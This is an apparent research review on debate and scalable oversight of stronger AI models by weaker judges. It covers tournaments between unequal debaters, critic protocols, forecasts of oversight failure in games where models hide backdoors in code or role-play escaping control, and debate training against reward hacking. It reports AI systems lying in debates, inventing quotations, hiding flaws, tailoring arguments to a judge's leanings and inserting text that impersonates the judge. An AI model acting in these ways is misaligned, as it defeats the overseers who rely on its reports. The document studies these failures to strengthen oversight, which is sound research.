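Leads of this size are realistic. GPT-4-Turbo's overall lead of 201 points over GPT-3.5-Turbo understates the difference in skill, because overall ratings come from win rates averaged over both answers. For example, the newer model in the table's second row wins 91% of its debates with the correct answer and 50% with the incorrect one. Its average of about 70% would correspond to a lead of only 150 points. Reversing this calculation turns an overall lead of 201 points into about 260 on the table's scale. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the honest side and GPT-4-Turbo as the dishonest side, the judge would be right about 41% of the time.

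All of this assumes that a single number can describe a debater's skill. A model might be excellent at explaining true claims and mediocre at lying, or its style might beat one opponent and fail against another. The estimate also assumes that the ratings carry over to pairings that never took place. And the table gives both debaters the same advantage, whereas Khan and colleagues found that less persuasive debaters had smaller ones. If a debater's skill $E$ lies midway between its two ratings and its advantage is $A$, then

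$$E_1^C - E_2^I = \frac{A_1 + A_2}{2} - (E_2 - E_1)$$

The average of the two models' advantages therefore offsets the liar's lead. If the older model's advantage is 100 points and the newer model's is 200, a lead of 150 points is enough to reduce the judge's accuracy to 50%.

The formula does agree with the limit from the uneven matches. For the match that GPT-4-Turbo won with 81.9%, it predicts that when GPT-3.5-Turbo is the honest side, the judge's accuracy is 32% if the average advantage is 200 points and 26% if it is 100. Both are below the limit of 36%.

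A judge who catches only 24% of lies can still help the manager. Suppose that one audit in ten is false and the newer model leads by 400 points. The judge then rejects 24% of the false audits but only 3% of the sound ones. If the older model wins the debate, the chance that the audit is false rises from 10% to about 47%, but if the newer model wins, it falls only to 8%. The manager should therefore treat a win for the older model as a serious warning, but take little reassurance when the newer model wins.

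### Why weaker debaters lost

Weaker debaters were at a disadvantage partly because they quoted carelessly. In the tournament, the stronger debaters quoted longer passages, and more of their quotations matched the story. Weaker debaters repeated themselves more and were more likely to make up quotations. GPT-4-Turbo made up fewer quotations than Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5-Turbo.

These mistakes can make the honest side lose the debate. While preparing the judge's instructions, Khan and colleagues relabelled one side's verified quotations as unverified in debates on 150 questions. The judge's accuracy was high when they did this to the dishonest side and low when they did it to the honest side. The honest debater's arguments were the same, but the judge no longer trusted its evidence.

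A developer could easily remove some of this handicap. A program could check each quotation before the debater submits it, so that the older model can correct a misquoted line of code. Equal word limits also help. When Khan and colleagues asked debaters for arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words, GPT-4-Turbo rated the longer ones higher, so a liar could gain an edge by writing more. Neither measure would help an honest debater who hasn't found the passage that settles the question.

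### When nothing is hidden from the judge

In the tournament, the judge couldn't read the story and relied on the debaters for every fact. Kenton and colleagues ran a smaller comparison that also included questions where nothing was hidden from the judge. Their five debaters ranged from Gemma 7B to a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that used the best of four drafts. They sampled 512 pairings. Each side made a single opening argument, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was the judge.

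All five debaters were more persuasive when they had the correct answer, but this advantage grew only slightly with skill on questions with a hidden article and showed no clear trend on questions with nothing hidden. (The ratings aren't directly comparable with the tournament's, because Kenton and colleagues divide by 500 in the rating formula instead of 400, so a 200-point lead predicts a win rate of 72% rather than 76%.) A small replication with seven models on grade-school mathematics also found that judges were no more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive.

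These results weaken one reason for optimism about debate, which is that the advantage of truth grew with the debaters' skill in the tournament. If that trend always held, better debaters would make debate more reliable, and a stronger liar would at least be more handicapped by having to defend a false answer. But the trend may be specific to questions about hidden texts, where a skilled honest debater can search the story for a decisive quotation.

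Differences in skill also mattered less on the questions with nothing hidden. The debaters' ratings were closer together, and the judge's accuracy varied less from one debater to the next. This should help a weaker honest side, because a judge who can work on the problem directly doesn't depend entirely on what the debaters choose to show. It probably doesn't help the manager much, because someone who can't follow the program may depend on the debaters almost as heavily as a judge who has never seen the story.

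A judge may also favour one debater for reasons unrelated to the quality of its arguments. The Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than its general ability would suggest, and Kenton and colleagues suspect that judges prefer arguments written by models from their own family. If the company used a smaller model from the newer model's family as the judge, that preference could add to the newer model's lead.

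### A critic that is better than the judge

The most encouraging evidence for a weaker opponent comes from a protocol in which the second model doesn't have to out-argue the first. Elasky and colleagues had one model, the *proposer*, solve a problem and argue for its solution. A second model, the *critic*, then read the solution and said whether it agreed. Unlike the opponent in open debate, the critic was free to agree. Both models spoke for two rounds, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the judge also decided after hearing only the proposer, as in open consultancy.

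The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, an abstract reasoning test in which the solver must produce exactly the right grid. Nothing was hidden from the judge, who saw both the problem and the proposed solution.

A judge who accepts every solution can still have high overall accuracy, so Elasky and colleagues used *macro-F1* instead. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for "correct" verdicts and one for "incorrect" verdicts. The score for "incorrect" verdicts combines the share of those verdicts that are right with the share of incorrect solutions that the judge catches, and the score for "correct" verdicts is calculated the same way. If a model solves 74% of the problems, a judge who accepts every solution is 74% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 42%.

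The experiments covered five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. The last column shows how often the judge worked through the problem itself when it reached a correct verdict, first without a critic and then with one.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Problems each solves alone | Gain in macro-F1 from adding a critic | Judge checks for itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74% and 65% | 14.0 points | 99%, then 98% |
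| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63% and 13% | 14.0 points | 88%, then 91% |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 61% and 29% | 15.7 points | 100%, then 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68% and 59% | 1.4 points (not significant) | 82%, then 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65% and 52% | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67%, then 53% |

The critic helped in three of the five pairings. In the first, the gain shrank to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions, but it was still significant. In all three, the critic helped mainly by getting the judge to accept fewer wrong solutions, which is the kind of improvement the manager needs. The share of wrong solutions the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions it rejected hardly changed.

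Elasky and colleagues explain the split with a condition they call a *usable advantage*. The critic has to be better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than a judge who has read the solution but no arguments. In the gpt-oss pairing the critic was slightly worse than the judge, and in the pairing with Qwen3-4B it was only 0.7 points better. The judge also has to treat the critic's objection as a claim to check, for instance by working through an input on which the program supposedly fails. The judges in the two unsuccessful pairings often just summarised what each side had said.

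The critic's effect depended on whether the stronger model was better than the judge at checking solutions. The more obvious explanation is that the stronger model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, but that was true in every pairing, including the two in which the critic made no difference.

Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and Elasky and colleagues present the condition as a hypothesis. Both parts of the condition held in the three successful pairings and neither held in the other two, so the experiment can't show whether a good critic would help a judge who doesn't check, or whether a mediocre critic would help a careful judge.

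The critic and the proposer were also the same model in every pairing, so the experiment didn't test a critic weaker than the proposer. But the condition depends only on how the critic compares with the judge. If it holds more generally, an older model could be a useful critic of a much stronger one, as long as the older model is better than the manager at recognising a bad audit and the manager checks the lines of code it points to.

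Rebuttals rarely changed the judge's verdict, which should also help a weaker critic. In the successful pairings, the verdict was the same on 94% to 99% of solutions whether the judge read the whole debate or only the opening statements. The older model might lose a long argument with the newer one, but it may only need to raise one objection that the manager can confirm.

A weaker critic would still help the judge less. In the successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 with a critic was within 3 points of the critic's own, so the critic's ability seems to limit how well the judge can do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the judge scores 65 alone, the newer model scores 80 as a critic and the older one scores 72. Switching to the older critic would then cut the judge's improvement by about half. The critics' errors were mostly failures to notice wrong solutions, and an older model would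 presumably miss more wrong solutions.

The largest uncertainty is how well the older model would catch deliberate flaws, because the wrong solutions were honest mistakes. A model hiding a security hole could put it where the older model is least likely to look, so the older model's score on ordinary mistakes would overstate how well it detects hidden flaws. The company could measure this by having the newer model hide flaws in test programs, then checking how many the older model finds and how often the manager confirms them.

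### Conviction and effort

Two debaters of equal ability can still differ in strength if only one of them is trying to win. Agarwal and Khanna (2025) created this inequality through the debaters' instructions in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*. They took questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. One copy of a model received the correct answer and had to explain it neutrally, without persuasive techniques. Another copy received a false answer and had to defend it forcefully and emotionally, without admitting doubt. A third copy read both statements, picked one and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. Neither debater could reply to the other.

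Their main measure gives more weight to mistakes that the judge makes confidently. If $c_i$ is the judge's confidence on question $i$, the score is

$$\frac{\text{sum of } c_i \text{ over the wrong verdicts}}{\text{sum of } c_i \text{ over all verdicts}}$$

For example, suppose the judge is wrong on 20 questions out of 100. If its confidence is 0.8 on those and 0.5 on the rest, the score is 16/56, or about 29%. A simple error rate would be 20% and would not reflect the judge's greater confidence on the questions it gets wrong.

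Agarwal and Khanna tested five small open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Most did best when each side had about 90 to 120 words. Shorter statements may not have given the honest side room to explain the facts, and longer ones may have made the liar's rhetoric more effective. Mistral 7B became easier to mislead again with longer statements, while Phi-4 14B didn't. Surprisingly, most of the models were also easier to mislead on ordinary questions than on those written to trick them, perhaps because a judge is less suspicious when the question looks harmless.

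It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the forceful style. The experiment has no comparison in which both sides argue neutrally, so the results can't distinguish a judge misled by rhetoric from one that didn't know the answer. Some of the questions may also have been flawed. Kenton and colleagues read twelve TruthfulQA debates that their judge had got wrong, and found that in six of them the question was ambiguous and the dishonest side had interpreted it in its own favour.

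The experiment illustrates a mistake a developer could easily make. A company might train its trusted model to argue in measured terms and admit uncertainty, then ask it to oppose a model that does neither. Honest debaters don't have to be neutral. The older model can stay truthful and still attack a false audit as forcefully as the newer model defends it.

Models argue more persuasively for positions they already hold, which can also help the dishonest side. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) showed this in an experiment with four models that also differed in skill. Each model debated all of the others. OpenAI's o3 won more than 70% of its debates and finished about 98 rating points ahead of the runner-up, Claude Sonnet 4.

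The position still affected the verdict more than the debater defending it did. For each question, the judge gave 24 verdicts on simultaneous debates, with different models on each side. On average, about 85% of those verdicts favoured the same position. Carro and colleagues conclude that the judge's own opinions played a large part. A stronger liar will have trouble persuading a judge who leans towards the truth, and a weaker honest debater must overcome both the opponent's skill and the judge's opinion if the judge leans the other way. These were moral and opinion questions, so the effect may be smaller when the debaters can point to facts.

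A strategic model could take advantage of a judge's leanings. In some runs, Carro and colleagues described the judge to the models before the models picked a side, and gave the judge views that conflicted with the model's own. The models often switched to the side the judge seemed to prefer, but did so much less often when they knew nothing about the judge. In the audit, the newer model might know that the manager is eager to release the program. Arguing that the program is safe would then be easier, and the older model would have to persuade a reluctant manager that it isn't.

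Speaking order can also make the sides unequal. When the debaters took turns instead of writing simultaneously, the judge favoured the second speaker in every pairing except o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash. Kenton and colleagues compared the same two formats on factual questions and found no significant difference in the judge's accuracy. Where the effect exists, a developer could use it to help a weaker, older model by always letting that model speak last. Neither experiment measured how many points of skill this would offset.

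### A person as the honest opponent

If no trusted model is good enough, the company could ask a person to argue against the audit. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how people compare with AI as persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages, typically for about 14 minutes, with a person or an AI model who tried to persuade them, and rated their agreement again.

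The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the policies, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did, while the AI models moved opinions by about 13. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each of 275 human persuaders, and none was larger than the AI average.

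Coaching helped only a little. The researchers invited the debaters back and let 43 of them practise against the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards, they made 54% more checkable factual claims per conversation, but they moved opinions by 9.7 points, which was not significantly better than before. The AI was still about 4 points ahead.

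The gap disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to the elite debaters' pace and message length. The elite debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write about 54 words per message, while the AI had answered almost at once with nearly 300 words. Under the limits, the AI did no better than the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of less than 2 points either way. The AI's advantage seems to have come mainly from how much information it could deliver, which a debate can restrict. Formats like the one Khan and colleagues used already give both sides the same number of words, and the AI can wait while a person writes.

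Each participant heard from only one persuader, so these conversations weren't debates. If the effects of two opposing persuaders simply subtracted, an elite debater's 8 points would reduce the AI's 13 to a net shift of 5 points toward the AI's side. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test whether the effects do subtract. The proposals also had no correct answers, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the truth would have helped a human debater.

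A knowledgeable judge should reduce the gap somewhat, because the AI's lead over the human persuaders was about 7 points among participants who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more.

To oppose a false audit, a person would first have to find the security hole in a program that outside experts would need months to check. That would probably be harder than persuading the manager. The elite debaters, by contrast, argued about public policies that they could research in a day. An older model might help by searching for suspicious code while the person argues the case, but none of these experiments tested such a team, or any human debater, against an AI that was lying.

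## Estimates of oversight success as the capability gap grows

The contests in the previous section were all between existing models, but a company planning how to oversee its next model needs to forecast how quickly oversight will get worse as that model gets better. In 2025, Engels and colleagues made such a forecast by fitting curves to the results of games between overseers and adversaries, then extending the curves to larger gaps in ability. They forecast a success rate of 51.7% for debate when a weak judge faces two strong debaters.

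### Two ratings and a line with two plateaus

Each game has an overseer, called the Guard, and an adversary, called the Houdini, which tries to get past it. Engels and colleagues had up to 14 language models play both roles, with every overseer facing every adversary. They used the win rates to calculate two Elo ratings for each model, one as overseer and one as adversary, because a model that is good at spotting deception may be bad at deceiving.

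They then compared these ratings with each model's general ability. As a measure of general ability they used its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. They expected the relationship to have three phases. A toddler loses every game of chess, and a slightly cleverer toddler still loses every game. Past some minimum ability $g_1$, skill starts to rise, which they model as a straight line. Past a higher level $g_2$, extra ability makes no difference because the player already plays perfectly, as many adults do at tic-tac-toe. If $g$ is general ability and $E$ is skill in the game, then

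$$E(g) = \begin{cases} E_1 & \text{if } g \leq g_1 \\ E_1 + \alpha\,(g - g_1) & \text{if } g_1 < g < g_2 \\ E_2 & \text{if } g \geq g_2 \end{cases}$$

The slope $\alpha$ is the number of points of skill that a model gains for each point of general ability.

Engels and colleagues checked this shape on a counting game in which players take turns adding between one and four to a total and win by reaching 21. They asked models to write programs that play it, and the ratings showed both plateaus. For the oversight games, they kept a plateau only if it improved the fit enough to justify the extra parameter. In their forecasts, they leave out the upper plateau and assume that skill keeps rising along the line.

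### Four games

| Game | What the overseer must do | Overseer's line | Adversary's line | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must find the one player secretly working against them | Rises, more steeply than the adversary's | Rises | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two debaters argue | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a flaw that the adversary hid in a program | Nearly flat | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
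| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a role-played story | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

The gap in the last column is the difference in general ability between the first overseer and the final adversary. Each rate is for an overseer that can work through intermediate models, using the number of steps most likely to succeed.

The slopes show whether oversight gets easier or harder as models improve, but not how hard it is to begin with. Wargames has nearly the same favourable slopes as debate but the lowest success rate, because the adversary's line is so far above the overseer's.

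Backdoor Code is the closest of the four to the manager's audit, with an older model inspecting a newer one's work. Adversaries gain a lot from greater capability, while overseers gain little. The adversaries improved because more capable models more often produced a flaw that worked at all. Overseers caught working flaws about equally often whichever model had written them. This kind of improvement has a ceiling, since a model can at most produce a working flaw on every attempt. The 10% estimate may therefore be too pessimistic, unless stronger models also learn to hide flaws better.

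The game also has no penalty for false alarms. In the setup that Engels and colleagues describe, the overseer sees only programs that contain a hidden flaw, so it would win every time by flagging every program. The 10% is a forecast of how models would judge the code, not a limit on what an overseer could catch. To release sound programs, a manager would also need to know how often the older model wrongly flags them.

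### What the debate figure measures

A judge who tosses a coin is right in 50% of debates, so a success rate of 51.7% is only 1.7 percentage points better than guessing. Engels and colleagues mention the 50% baseline, but it is easy to miss. According to a summary of their work on the website of an institute that supported it, debate "looks workable" at this rate. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), which studies deception in negotiations between models of unequal ability, reports the results as success rates below 52%. That is correct, but it groups debate's near-chance result with three rates under 14%. Elasky and colleagues note that debate had the highest rate of the four games, which is also true, although debate had a much higher baseline.

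Both debaters count as the adversary, so the adversary wins whenever the judge picks the wrong answer, even though one debater argued for the right one. The 400-point gap is therefore between the judge and the debaters.

The debaters, called Alice and Bob in the appendix, were almost certainly copies of one model. They argued for three rounds, with Alice speaking first. The appendix doesn't state which model played each part, but Engels and colleagues report one win rate for each pairing of an overseer with an adversary, and the adversary is the only debating model in each pairing.

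When a model becomes more capable, it argues better for the wrong answer, and its copy argues better for the right one. These improvements cancel out, so the adversary's rating stays flat unless the correct-side advantage changes.

Engels and colleagues call the flat line promising because it suggests that a specialised overseer could remain effective against extremely persuasive agents. That holds if an equally persuasive agent is arguing for the truth. The line would be flat whether general ability had no effect on persuasiveness or had an enormous effect that cancelled out because the debaters were copies of the same model. A stronger liar would be no more dangerous than a weak one in the first case, but would usually beat a weaker honest debater in the second. The tournament between unequal debaters in Khan and colleagues' work suggests that the second case is closer to reality.

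The 50% baseline also depends on the two sides being equally strong. Engels and colleagues expect the success rate for debate to level off at about 50% as the capability gap grows, which makes sense when the debaters are copies of the same model and the judge can't tell them apart. But when the dishonest debater is stronger, the judge can do worse than chance, as in the most uneven of Khan and colleagues' matches.

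The same method could measure the side gap if each debate had three ratings instead of two, for the judge, the honest debater and the dishonest debater. Engels and colleagues used 13 models in the debate game and had two copies of the same model debate each other, which gives 169 combinations of judge and debaters. Letting the two debaters be different models would raise that to 2,197, but testing a sample would be enough to fit the ratings.

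### Overseeing through intermediate models

If the newest model is too strong for the older one to oversee, the company could put a model of intermediate ability between them. The older model oversees the intermediate one, and if that succeeds, the company trusts the intermediate model to oversee the newest. Engels and colleagues call this *nested scalable oversight*. Adding a step narrows the capability gap between each overseer and the model it oversees, but it also adds another chance to fail, because the process succeeds only if every step does.

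Suppose both slopes are 1, so that each point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role. Let $G$ be the gap in general ability between the first overseer and the final adversary, $S$ the gap in their skill at the game, and $n$ the number of equal steps. The chance that the whole chain succeeds is

$$P(n) = \left(\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(S - G + G/n)/400}}\right)^{n}$$

If the general gap is 400 points and the skill gap is 200, the overseer in a single step is 200 points behind and wins 24% of the time. With two steps, the intermediate model is 200 points less skilled as an adversary than the newest model, which puts it level with the first overseer. As an overseer, it is 200 points more skilled than the first one, which puts it level with the newest model. Each contest is therefore 50–50, and the chance that both steps succeed is 25%, one percentage point higher than with a single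 step.

The outcome depends mainly on $G - S$, the overseer's lead over an adversary of equal general ability. The general gap is 400 points throughout the table.

| Skill gap ($S$) | Overseer's lead at equal ability ($G - S$) | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0 | 9% | 6% | 3% |
| 200 | 200 | 24% | 25% | 21% |
| 0 | 400 | 50% | 58% | 56% |
| −200 | 600 | 76% | 83% | 82% |

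In the first row, overseers and adversaries of equal ability are evenly matched. Halving the gap raises the overseer's chance of winning each contest from 9% to 24%, but winning two in a row at 24% is less likely than winning once at 9%. With a general gap of 400 points, two steps give the overseer a better chance than one only if its lead at equal ability is more than about 174 points.

Intermediate models are much more valuable when the gap is large and the game strongly favours the overseer. Engels and colleagues prove that, as the overseer's lead grows without limit, the best number of steps approaches

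$$\frac{G \ln 10}{400}$$

That is 2.3 steps for a gap of 400 points and 8.6 for a gap of 1,500. When failures are already rare, going from one step to two across a 400-point gap prevents only about a third of them. Across a 1,500-point gap, failure is about 240 times less likely with nine steps than with one.

The best number of steps changes when the slopes are unequal. If overseers improve faster than adversaries, each contest is easier than the one before, which favours more steps. In Backdoor Code, adversaries improve faster, so the overseer's early lead shrinks and eventually disappears. The best plan there uses two steps for some medium-sized gaps and one step for large ones. If the adversary's slope is zero, intermediate models can't help, because the first overseer's initial opponent is as skilled as the final one and every later contest only adds another way to fail. Debate comes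 close to this case, with an adversary slope that Engels and colleagues describe as near zero.

The calculation also multiplies the chances of success as if the steps were independent. In the example with two 50–50 contests, the true chance that both succeed could be anywhere from 0%, if one always failed when the other succeeded, to 50%, if they always succeeded or failed together. A bigger assumption is that winning one contest makes the intermediate model trustworthy. If the older model catches the intermediate one hiding a flaw, the company has learned that the intermediate model is dishonest and would still have to fix it before asking it to inspect the newest model.

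Each overseer in the chain also has to examine the next model's work. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) instead considers a stack of judges in which the second reads only the first's output, the third reads only the second's, and so on. It proves that no judge in such a stack can have more information than the one before. If the first judge's report on a code audit doesn't mention a line with a security hole, the later judges can't find it, however capable they are. The proof doesn't cover stacks that pass along extra evidence, such as a record of the sources a model consulted.

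All of the estimates fall far short of the standards that Engels and colleagues take from other industries, such as the US limit of one aircraft fatality per 100,000 flight hours. For oversight to fail in only one of every 100,000 contests, the overseer would have to be 2,000 points more skilled than the adversary. Oversight also has to succeed with every new model. If each one had a 1% chance of permanently escaping control, the chance of still having control after 69 models would be below 50%.

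### How far to trust the curves

The estimates at 400 points extrapolate beyond the data. The tested models had general ratings from 1103 to 1377, a range of 274 points, so at least one end of a 400-point gap must fall outside that range. In Backdoor Code, the strongest adversaries rarely did better than 50% against even the weakest overseers, and the 10% success rate for overseers comes from extending the two lines.

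Small changes in the fit can make a large difference at that distance. Engels and colleagues wrote in a blog post that success in their games falls to nearly zero once the gap passes about 1,000 points, but in the final paper, success at debate levels off near 50%. They also described the adversary's line in Wargames as rising slowly in the post and as mostly flat in the paper. The debate curves are based on only 20 questions from each of four datasets, and a judge whose true accuracy is 70% could easily score anywhere from 50% to 90% on 20 questions. Judges improved with general ability on three of the datasets, but their line was mostly flat on the fourth, a set of yes-or-no questions called BoolQ.

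Engels and colleagues ran most of the experiments between February and April 2025, and the strongest model was a version of GPT-4o. Models have improved so much since then that the curves for current models could have different slopes or reach a plateau. Engels and colleagues also acknowledge that chat ratings measure ability imperfectly, because people may vote for a friendly or well-formatted answer over a more intelligent one.

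Engels and colleagues asked ordinary chat models to act as deceptive adversaries, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused to play Wargames so often that they left it out. A low rating as an adversary may therefore reflect unwillingness as well as lack of skill. The researchers would have preferred to train models to behave as adversaries, but they couldn't fine-tune the many models that were proprietary. Wargames is especially far from a real test, since a third model decides whether the AI in the story escapes, and describing an escape is much easier than carrying one out.

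General ability may not determine how good an overseer is. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested nine language models on detecting a signal whose strength the researchers could vary. At full strength, the signal was a simple mismatch that a 20-line program could find every time, yet the models averaged only 60.9% accuracy and the best reached 70%. More capable models didn't do noticeably better, although a sample of nine would reveal only a strong relationship. When the researchers told models what to compare, accuracy rose to between 99.7% and 100%. An older model might therefore oversee much better than its general rating suggests if someone knows what to tell it to look for.

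Elasky and colleagues also found that the judge's raw ability didn't predict whether a critic would help it. A reader commenting on *When does debate help a weak judge*, a LessWrong post about the experiment, objected that its main measure, macro-F1, can rise when a judge only changes how often it approves solutions. If half of the solutions are correct, a judge that approves 90% of them at random scores about 40%, while one that approves 50% at random scores 50%. A change in approval rate probably doesn't explain the improvement. A judge that had only become more willing to reject solutions would also have rejected more correct ones, but the share of correct solutions rejected hardly changed in the pairings where the critic helped.

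The same reader thought a critic who is free to agree is more like an assistant to the judge than a debate opponent, and wanted tests in a properly adversarial setting. Engels and colleagues did make their models compete, but the two competitors in their debates were equally strong.

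## Training both sides from one model

Matching the two sides makes more sense when developers use debate to train a model, as OpenAI proposed in 2018, and not only to check its answers. Suppose the company trains its newest model to argue both for and against an audit's findings, and rewards whichever side convinces the judge. The copy attacking a false audit has then had the same training as the copy defending it, so the company doesn't have to find a separate honest opponent as strong as its newest model.

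This defence holds only if models get better at refuting arguments as they get better at making them, a condition that Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) state in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Otherwise, the dishonest side could win more and more often even while the two copies stayed equal in ability.

### Learning to debate by self-play

Arnesen and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to debate questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judge couldn't. The model wrote two versions of a speech, and copies of it completed the debate from each one. For each version, the judge, a GPT-4-Turbo model tuned on human verdicts, then gave its confidence in the speaker's answer. Training made the version that led to higher confidence more likely, without using the answer key to set the rewards.

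The fully trained model beat the version it started from in 82.5% of their matches, with each match covering both sides of a question. An opponent frozen at the start would therefore have ended up much weaker than the model in training. The judge was right 4 percentage points more often when both debaters were fully trained than when both were the starting version. Training a consultant in a similar way made it more convincing but didn't make the judge more accurate.

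Arnesen and colleagues also compared debate with two stronger forms of consultancy. The figures are averages over several stages of training.

| Protocol | What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One consultant, arguing for an assigned answer | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | A consultant for each answer, in separate transcripts whose scores are averaged | 72% |
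| Double consultancy | A consultant for each answer, in one transcript | 75% |
| Debate | Two debaters who can reply to each other | 77% |

The judge was 9 points more accurate with debate than with single consultancy, but double consultancy, in which neither side can answer the other, was already 7 points better than single consultancy. One-round debates, which leave no chance to reply, were as accurate as two-round debates. The judge therefore seems to have benefited mainly from comparing the evidence for both answers. By the end of training, debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as they had at the start, while consultants quoted less and repeated themselves.

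The experiment therefore supports training both sides together, but it doesn't show that refutation keeps up with argument, because refutation hardly mattered in it. Refutation could matter much more for a false audit that contains hundreds of true statements. In a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael pointed out another gap: experiments had made the supervisor more accurate, but the goal is to train a more accurate model.

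### Training a solver against a critic

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind experiment from August 2026, measured the accuracy of the model itself. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model tries many answers, and another model's verdicts determine which ones training makes more likely. The danger is *reward hacking*, in which the model learns to win favourable verdicts without getting the answers right.

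The researchers trained a model in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout. It could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it. There were three arrangements:

- With one turn, Alice writes a solution, and the judge decides whether her final answer is correct.
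- With two turns, Bob criticises the solution before the judge decides.
- With three turns, Alice also replies to Bob.

One model played both Alice and Bob, so training in either role changed the weights it used for both. The judge gave eight separate verdicts on each solution. If six accepted it, Alice earned 0.75 and Bob 0.25. For comparison, the researchers also trained the model alone with rewards from the answer key, to estimate how well it could do with perfect feedback.

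| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, after reading Alice alone | 72.6% |
| Judge, after reading Alice and Bob | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge's verdicts and the answer key (2.1 of 4.7 points). This modest gain comes from only three runs with Alice alone, four with debate and one with the answer key.

The results after the peak matter more, because a company with no answer key wouldn't know when to stop training and needs a method that doesn't do damage if training goes on too long. When Alice worked alone, her accuracy fell after the peak while her reward kept rising, but with Bob, her accuracy stayed near its peak.

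The researchers tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts have no relation to the truth:

$$\text{MCC} = (a - b)\sqrt{\frac{p\,(1 - p)}{r\,(1 - r)}}$$

Here $a$ is the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts, $b$ the share of incorrect solutions that it accepts, $p$ the share of all solutions that are correct, and $r$ the share of all solutions that it accepts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70 out of 100 solutions are correct. At first, the judge accepts 63 correct solutions and 15 incorrect ones. After Alice learns to be more convincing, it accepts 69 correct solutions and 27 incorrect ones. The judge now accepts 96 of Alice's solutions instead of 78, and its accuracy falls only from 78% to 72%, but its MCC falls from 0.44 to 0.20. In the experiment, the judge's MCC declined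 steadily when Alice worked alone and stayed stable for much longer when Bob took part.

Alice's tricks were crude. By 30% of the way through training without Bob, she was inserting comments that impersonated the judge or Bob about 90% of the time. The judge's written reasoning shrank from 3,000 words to 500 during training. When she trained with Bob, Alice didn't develop the same tricks, though she still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

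Bob had to keep learning for this to work. In preliminary runs with fixed critics, Alice did about as well as she did alone, or worse. This is the most direct evidence for the argument for equal sides, and it counts against using an older model as a permanent opponent in training. Competition without criticism didn't help either, because when the judge compared two of Alice's solutions and picked the better one, she learned to exploit the judge even faster.

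### A weaker judge

The standard judge could solve many of the problems, so it may not have needed much help. To widen the judge gap, the researchers switched off its hidden reasoning and limited its response to fewer than fifty words. The weakened judge became more reliable with each added turn, from one to three, and Alice's accuracy rose in the same order. The third turn had brought no advantage with the standard judge. With three turns, the weakened judge trained Alice almost as well as the standard judge did with two.

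Extra debate can therefore make up for some of a judge's weakness when both sides come from one model, but it didn't make the arguments honest. Bob invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem, and Alice replied with capital letters and accusations. Her solutions still improved, perhaps because correct ones remained the easiest to defend.

### What a safety case would have to show

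A company that relied on debate training would need reasons to believe that it had worked. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) set out what those reasons might look like in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one concerns a model that does AI research inside the company that built it, and it rests on four claims:

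1. Training has brought both debaters close to a point where neither could gain much from any other strategy.
2. At that point, the model's answers are wrong in at most a small share of cases.
3. The error rate stays low in deployment.
4. The model can't cause unacceptable harm with so few errors.

None of these claims follows from the debaters having the same weights. Two copies can have equal ability and one can still play better than the other, or both can play badly.

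### When one role is easier

In the August 2026 experiment, Alice and Bob shared weights but had different jobs. In early runs, Bob's criticisms grew much longer, and he soon won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long answers. The researchers fixed this by limiting his criticisms to 50, 100 or 150 words. Developers can therefore balance the roles, but a short limit can stop Bob from explaining a subtle error. The researchers think that debate training will end in judge hacking unless the rules restrain the players.

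Telling Bob to be honest did not change his behavior. He became the same nitpicking critic whether his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions or to present the strongest evidence against Alice, because his reward was higher when the judge rejected her solution.

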